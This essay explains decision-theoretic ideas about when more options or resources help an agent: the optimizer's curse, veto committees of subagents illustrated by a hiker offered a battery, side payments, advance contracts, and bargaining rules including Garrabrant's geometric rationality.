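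Discounting scores requires knowledge too. In the earlier example, an agent that knew how the scores arose would reject everything that scored 2 and get the full value of 1 from any menu. Now suppose that 15% of new options score 2, and that some of these really are worth 2. If one in three is genuine and the rest are worthless, picking one gives the agent 0.67 on average, so it should stay with the option worth 1. If two in three are genuine, the average is 1.33, and it should switch. The scores are the same in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, the agent needs to know the true value of some options that scored 2, for instance from its past choices.

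The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse is a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards the average, and moves less reliable estimates further. If the options' true values have mean 0 and variance t, and an estimate's error has variance e, the agent multiplies the estimate by t/(t + e).

Suppose project A has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 2, and project B has an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. The table shows how the corrected estimates depend on how much projects really differ.

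| Standard deviation of true values | Corrected estimate for A | Corrected estimate for B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.97 | A |

So the agent has to know how accurate each estimate is and how much the true values vary. If all the estimates were equally accurate, the correction would lower the agent's expectations without changing its choice.

An agent that makes many similar decisions can learn these things from its records, but it has no such records for a new kind of decision. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) develops a correction of this kind for large numbers of experiments. In simulations and in real experiments at Meta, the correction reduced bias more than existing methods, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong.

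The same holds for best-of-N sampling. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best number of samples needs some answers whose true quality is known. Yano and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that the scores form two groups and that the group with the higher average consists of right answers. Their early-stopping rule improved accuracy where too much sampling was doing harm, but not where accuracy was still rising. If the higher-scoring group consisted of wrong answers, the rule could stop sampling at the wrong time.

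A simpler safeguard is to remember the choice from the smaller menu and go back to it, which also works when options take effort to inspect. A system that has generated 512 answers can always return the first one. Monotonicity then holds for any agent that can tell when its judgement of the new options is too poor to rely on and is willing to ignore them. An agent that *always* ignored new options would be safe from bad scores but would gain nothing from a larger menu. The safeguard also doesn't help with temptation, because the dieter who orders the same salad as before still has to resist the fish.

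## When one subagent's loss ends unanimous agreement

A dieter who orders salad but longs for the fish has subagents with conflicting goals, like Thaler's planner and doer. Whether more resources benefit such an agent depends on what each subagent gains or loses and on how they decide together. If any subagent can block a change, one subagent's loss may stop the agent from acquiring something useful, even if that loss hardly matters to the agent as a whole.

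### Wentworth's veto committee

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, so it never swaps one for the other. The agent isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would accept free swaps in either direction. No ordinary utility function fits this behaviour, but a committee of two does, if one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

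| Pizza | Utility to pepperoni member | Utility to mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two members form a *veto committee*, a group of subagents that makes a change only if no member expects it to lower that member's utility. The committee will therefore swap plain cheese for any other pizza, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom.

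Wentworth argues that a veto committee can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. The method is to place the options in a space so that B is at least as high as A in every dimension exactly when the agent would swap A for B. Each dimension is one member's utility. The pizza example needs two dimensions, and more complicated preferences may need more. An agent can therefore behave like a committee even if it has no visible parts.

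The argument doesn't cover uncertain outcomes, and Wentworth calls extending it to them an open problem. He thinks people are more like negotiating committees than single maximisers. A commenter on the post suggested that a majority of subagents might decide, rather than all of them, at least in people who struggle with themselves. Another replied that only subagents strong enough to block a particular decision have to agree to it. If so, giving every subagent a veto describes people only roughly, and a weak subagent may lose out and be unable to prevent it.

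### Why no member would object

Suppose a veto committee with resources r would follow plan x, and someone offers it more resources for free. If all four conditions behind the inclusion proof hold, the committee can leave the extra resources unused and still follow x, which is worth as much to every member as before. If each member can also veto any departure from x, then each gets at least what x would have given it, whatever the committee does with the extra resources. No member therefore has grounds to object to the offer, regardless of its goal.

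This is the inclusion proof applied to each member. In Tarsney's terms, inclusion rules out objections, but it doesn't mean that every member gains.

The veto over departures from x is essential. Suppose one of a carpenter's subagents wants her to make as many chairs as possible, and another wants as many shelves as possible. A chair takes one plank and two hours of work, while a shelf takes two planks and one hour. With 12 planks and 12 hours a week, she can make at most eight pieces of furniture, four chairs and four shelves. Then she gets another 12 hours a week without giving anything up.

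If she maximises the number of pieces, she will now make 12 chairs and no shelves. The subagent that wants shelves is worse off, although the extra hours have no upkeep or side effects. If that subagent could veto any plan with fewer than four shelves, she would still make four of each because she has no wood for more, and the extra hours would change nothing.

The unanimity argument must therefore also assume that no member ends up with less influence over the larger stock of resources. This assumption can fail in a market, where a trader's influence depends on wealth. Wentworth treats the distribution of wealth as a hidden state of the market, because two markets with the same prices may choose differently if different traders are rich. Similarly, if an acquisition gives one subagent more influence over later decisions, the others may have reason to veto it even if it doesn't harm them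 now.

### What a large group can agree on

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, an online essay, suggests that large groups with varied goals will tend to pursue the resources and abilities that are useful for almost any goal. As a group grows, it can achieve more, but fewer subgoals are useful to every member, and those that remain must be very general. For example, a chess player and a gardener may have no use for each other's equipment, but money is useful to both.

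According to the essay, such groups are likely to want better ways to communicate and organise. They may also prefer resources they can share without loss, such as administrator access to a computer system, to resources they must divide, such as money. This preference fits the unanimity argument, because sharing access leaves each member with as much as before, while dividing money can start a dispute over the shares.

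However, the essay assumes that the members' goals don't conflict, and it describes its own idea as somewhere between trivial and false. Agreement can also be harder in a larger group. Suppose that keeping a resource places a small burden on every member, and that each member independently has a 95% chance of gaining enough from the resource to make up for that burden. Then the chance that none of n members objects is 0.95ⁿ.

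| Members | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

A large veto committee may therefore have almost no chance of approving a resource that benefits almost everyone. If keeping the resource had no downside, members with no use for it wouldn't object, and the size of the group wouldn't affect approval.

### Three subagents and a battery

Suppose a hiker can have a large battery for free before a long walk. One of her subagents wants to photograph birds, one wants to write to her friends, and one wants to look at the stars. The battery would power her camera and phone, but it wouldn't help her look at the stars. Its weight would tire her, which would lower each subagent's utility by 1.

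| Subagent | Benefit | Share of upkeep | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Letter-writer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stargazer | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The stargazer vetoes the battery, although the total gain is 5. If the battery weighed nothing, the stargazer would have no reason to object.

Agreement can survive a failed condition. If the stargazer could use the battery to power a small telescope and gained 1.5 from it, its net change would be 0.5 and everyone would accept. The weight removes the guarantee that nobody will object, but agreement ends only if some member loses on balance.

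But a subagent that gains nothing has no benefit to offset even a tiny loss. If the battery were so light that its weight reduced each subagent's gain by only 0.01, the net changes would be 4.99, 2.99 and −0.01, and the stargazer would still veto it. The weight would barely matter to a single agent that added up the same numbers.

Raising the photographer's benefit from 5 to 500 wouldn't change the vote either. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this kind of insensitivity a *preferential gap*. Someone may be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not help them decide. Someone indifferent between the two would then take the egg and the dollar.

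The subagents can also veto giving up something the hiker already has. If she had packed the battery before they could vote, the photographer and the letter-writer would refuse to leave it behind. She would keep carrying it even if she passed a shop that would take it for free. So a veto committee may be unable to discard a resource that is harming one of its members, even when the agent as a whole could easily dispose of it.

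### Why one willing holder is enough in a market

Now suppose the photographer, the letter-writer and the stargazer are three separate hikers. The photographer can take the battery and carry it alone. Even if she loses 3 by carrying it, as much as the subagents would have lost together, she still gains 2 overall. The stargazer doesn't need to want the battery, because he doesn't have to carry it.

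Bergstrom's condition for ruling out negative prices works the same way, since it requires only one consumer or firm that can absorb any amount of an unwanted good. A group of traders can therefore accept a resource that most of them would refuse to hold.

Wentworth also describes a market as a kind of veto committee, because traders accept only exchanges that don't make them worse off. But a trader normally has no reason to block a purchase that affects only someone else's holdings, whereas the hiker's subagents share one body and one stock, so all of them feel the weight. They often share attention too, because reading about batteries leaves the hiker less time for everything else. Side effects can make separate traders resemble subagents. If the battery might explode in a shared tent, the stargazer has a reason to object no matter who carries it.

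### Paying the member that loses

The photographer could compensate the stargazer by giving up some of the hiker's morning time so that she can stay up later. Suppose this reduces the photographer's gain by 1 and gives 1 to the stargazer. The net changes are then 3, 2 and 0, and no subagent objects.

The photographer could give up as much as 4 without becoming worse off, and the letter-writer up to 2. If members can transfer value without waste, they can make any acquisition acceptable to everyone as long as the total gain is not negative. A transfer that loses some value may still work. Here the photographer alone can compensate the stargazer if the stargazer receives at least a quarter of what the photographer gives up.

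*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how much such transfers can matter. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. If they can divide only the tokens, two standard bargaining solutions give them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob can also pay Alice, he can take all the tokens and give her half the proceeds, leaving them with $500 million each. A commenter thought that Alice had no reason to expect more than a dollar, the most she could get from the tokens without Bob. So people may agree that a payment would increase the total but disagree about how large it should be.

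Subagents rarely have money, but they may be able to offer each other time, attention or influence instead. The essay mentions a design by Andrew Critch in which an AI system serves several people with different beliefs and gives more weight in later decisions to those who predict better. A subagent could likewise offer some of its future influence in return for consent today. However, a subagent that gives up too much may be unable to protect itself later.

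Compensation also gives members a reason to exaggerate. If the stargazer pretends that it would lose 3 from the battery, it may receive 3. But if it insists on 7, the others will give up on the battery, because together they would gain only 6. Negotiations can therefore fail even when a suitable payment exists, particularly if nobody can check how much a member would really lose.

### Keeping separate stocks

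Another solution is to give each subagent its own resources and charge the upkeep only to those that benefit. Suppose a person sets aside separate budgets for photography, letters and astronomy. If storing a shared battery at home costs 3 in rent, the photography and letter budgets can pay 1.5 each. The net changes are then 3.5, 1.5 and 0, so no subagent objects.

This works for rent because the person can choose which budget to pay it from. It doesn't work for the weight of a battery on a walk, because the hiker can't be tired only while she takes photographs. The fat a small bird carries causes the same problem, because it slows the whole bird. Thieves who attack someone for her money also endanger every goal she has, whichever budget the money came from.

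Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, suggests setting clear boundaries between what different subagents control. He worries that an agent may become dysfunctional if many subagents weigh in on every decision. Boundaries would reduce the number of vetoes, but they are fair to a subagent only if decisions outside its area don't make it worse off.

### Contracts made in advance

Members can also agree to accept some losses before they know which offers will come. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a veto committee has an incentive to do this. The post withdraws Wentworth's earlier claim that incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, need not be a problem. It credits Nate Soares with the objection, and he wrote up the debate in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

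Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping.

| Topping | Utility to John | Utility to David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gave up one veto, they could get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

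Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If each can veto a change, they always keep what they have, so John gets 1.5 on average and David gets 2. If they agree in advance to accept both changes, John averages 2 and David averages 2.5.

The contract may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy the other 80%. David gets 2.6 on average with the vetoes but only 2.2 with the contract, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with only a one-in-four probability, the pair will have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni will replace mushroom.

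| Agreement | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give up a veto | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives up a veto, David does so a quarter of the time | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such contracts would eventually turn a veto committee into a single utility maximiser. If they are right, a small loss to one member on one occasion wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from acquiring a resource. For example, the hiker's three subagents might expect three offers, each with net changes of 4, 2 and −1, and each subagent might get each amount once. They could then gain 5 each by agreeing to accept all three offers. If they voted on each offer separately, the subagent that stood to lose would veto it, and they would all get nothing. But if the stargazer expected to lose every time, it would need some other reason to sign the contract.

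Wentworth and Lorell state several limits. Members with different beliefs about future offers may not find a contract that appeals to all of them, although bets or insurance might help. The value of a trade can also change as members learn more or run out of time, so the contract may have to specify how to respond to new information. Bargaining may also fail. The model is inconsistent too, because its members plan ahead when they sign a contract but ignore the future when they vote. This combination makes more sense if a designer or evolution sets the preferences beforehand.

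There may also be nothing outside the agent to enforce the contract. Ngo points out that a later version of an agent may be under great pressure to break promises that an earlier version made by mistake. He suggests that the agent may keep them anyway, because if it breaks its past self's promises, it can hardly expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. He presents this as speculation that needs a formal theory.

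### Thornley's criticism of the veto rule

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that they had considered only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, which is to veto offers by comparing each one with the current option and ignoring what comes next. An agent that looks ahead can do better without completing its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley had already proposed that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier.

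In the pizza example, suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy, then pepperoni if they accept. An agent that looks ahead can accept both changes because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, without deciding how anchovy compares with mushroom or pepperoni. Thornley adds that if the agent can't look ahead, it won't know what it missed, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change its preferences.

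Petersen (2023) develops this reply formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He proves that, under stated conditions, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid plans that are worse than others available to it, even when it is uncertain about the future. He also argues that the rule it follows to avoid them wouldn't gradually make its preferences complete. The dispute matters to Thornley and Petersen because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down.

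Their reply is convincing for a single agent that can follow a plan, but less complete for subagents that keep their vetoes. Once the pizza has anchovy on it, David has a reason to block the change to pepperoni. John will agree to the anchovy only if he can trust David not to block that change. The subagents may therefore need a binding agreement even if they don't need complete preferences.

Looking ahead helps with acquisitions only when a later offer can make up for a subagent's loss. If the hiker expects another offer that would change the subagents' utilities by −1, 0 and 3, that offer and the battery together bring them 3, 2 and 2, so a committee that can commit to both will accept. If the battery is the only offer, the stargazer still loses 1.

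### Other ways to decide

Whether the subagents accept the battery also depends on the rule they use. Under majority vote, they accept it two to one. The changes sum to +5, so they also accept it under a rule that maximises the sum.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Diffractor summarises in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, gives a theoretical argument for the sum. If a group's utility function ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every member does, then it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Such a group can act even when its members are not unanimous.

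The group's decision depends on the weights, however. If the stargazer had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the weighted sum would be 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the group would refuse the battery. Changing the units can reverse the decision in the same way. A member's preferences don't determine whether its loss should count as 1 or 10, and a loss of 10 would make the unweighted sum negative.

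Nash bargaining, which *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes, avoids the problem of units. Each member works out what it would get without an agreement and discards every option that would leave it worse off. The group then multiplies the members' gains and picks the option with the highest product. Doubling one member's numbers doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. Discarding options first is necessary because the product of two losses is positive. Otherwise, a battery that brought changes of 4, −2 and −1 would score 8.

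If the fallback is to leave the battery behind, Nash bargaining rejects it because the stargazer would lose 1. If the photographer pays exactly 1, the stargazer gains nothing and the product is 0, the same as for leaving the battery behind. With a payment of t from the photographer to the stargazer, the product is

(4 − t) × 2 × (t − 1).

This is highest when t is 2.5, which leaves the subagents with gains of 1.5, 2 and 1.5. If all of them can make payments, Nash bargaining gives each a third of the total gain, or about 1.67. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that when there is enough of a resource that everyone values in proportion to its amount, Nash bargaining maximises the total gain and splits it equally.

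A group could instead multiply the members' *total* utilities. Suppose each subagent has a utility of 10 before the battery arrives. The product is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 without the battery and 14 × 12 × 9 = 1,512 with it, so the group accepts.

| Rule | No payment | Photographer pays 1 | Photographer pays 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto committee | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Majority vote | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
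| Sum of changes | Accepts (+5) | Accepts (+5) | Accepts (+5) |
| Nash bargaining from the status quo | Rejects | Tie (0) | Accepts (4.5) |
| Product of total utilities | Accepts (1,512) | Accepts (1,560) | Accepts (1,587) |

The product of totals can rise even when one member loses, if the others gain enough in proportion. Here, gains of 40% and 20% outweigh a loss of 10%. But the result depends on how much the losing member starts with. If the stargazer started with 2 instead of 10, the same loss of 1 would lower the product from 200 to 168, and the group would refuse the battery.

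### Garrabrant's geometric rationality

These last two rules use the same formula with different zero points. Subtracting 10 from each subagent's total turns the product of totals into the product of gains that Nash bargaining uses. Scott Garrabrant's theory of *geometric rationality* generalises the formula by letting members have different weights. The group chooses the option that maximises

U₁^p₁ × U₂^p₂ × … × Uₙ^pₙ,

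where each U is a member's expected utility, measured from its zero point, and the weights p add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the geometric mean. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, shows that if everyone can gain at once, there is a way to scale the members' utilities so that the Nash choice maximises both the average and the utility of the worst-off member.

Whether the hiker should take the battery depends on where each member's zero lies, which the theory doesn't determine. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes that Garrabrant's approach works best for things with a natural zero, such as dollars or coconuts. Goals such as looking at the stars have no obvious zero. If each member's zero is its position without the battery, any member that would lose from taking the battery can block the decision. If the zero is lower, the group can accept some losses.

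The theory also lets members accept losses in one possible future in exchange for gains in another. In an example from Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Alice wants to move to Atlanta and her husband Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would greatly prefer. Suppose their utilities are as follows.

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
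|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were not an option, they would choose Boston. But if they decide before hearing about the job, they should plan to move to Atlanta if Bob doesn't get it. That plan gives them expected utilities of 2.2 and 8.2, with a product of about 18.0. Planning to move to Boston would give them 2.0 and 8.4, with a product of 16.8. Bob accepts a worse city if he doesn't get the job because he expects to do so well if he does.

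This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which adding the same chance of California to both options must not change the choice between Atlanta and Boston. Garrabrant rejects the axiom and defends the couple's preference for fairness across possible outcomes. Such an agent might refuse a battery on one walk and accept an identical one on another, because its subagents had different prospects when they made the plan.

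Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) present a related model in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They ask whether a group can combine its members' distributions so that every member expects more utility than it would under its own distribution.

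Lee and colleagues prove that averaging the distributions can never make some members better off without making others worse off. If there are at least three outcomes, everyone can be made better off by taking the geometric mean and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, one subagent might give three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, while another gives them 90%, 2% and 8%. Each expects a utility of −0.375 under its own distribution. The ordinary average lowers this to −0.417, but the geometric mean raises it to −0.360 because it puts more probability on the outcome they both favour. They also show that, for some groups, no set of positive weights makes every member better off. Their model isn't about acquiring resources, but it is further evidence that changing how a group combines its goals can benefit every member only in some groups.

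### Who counts as a member

All these rules except the simple sum can give different answers if one divides the agent differently. In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, Garrabrant gives the example of someone who wants to spend time saving the world and playing video games, with weights of two-thirds and one-third. She may be in any of five possible worlds, and an hour's work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on.

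If one subagent represents the wish to play games in all five worlds, bargaining concentrates the games in the worlds where work does the least good. But a person who wants to play games may care only about playing in the world she is actually in. Garrabrant therefore gives each world its own game-playing subagent with a fifth of the original subagent's weight.

| World | Time spent working, one game-playing subagent | Time spent working, five game-playing subagents |
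|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |

The hiker's decision also depends on how the subagents are divided. If the photographer and the stargazer were one subagent with their combined interests, it would have a net gain of 3. The letter-writer would still gain 2, so nobody would veto the battery. But the letter-writer could also be split into a subagent that writes to friends, with a benefit of 2.8, and one that writes to a cousin, with a benefit of 0.2. If each bore half of the letter-writer's cost, the cousin's correspondent would lose 0.3 and could veto the battery too.

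Combining subagents in this way can remove a veto but never create one, whereas splitting them can. So to predict whether the hiker will take the battery, an observer has to know both what her goals are and which of them can stop her from packing it.
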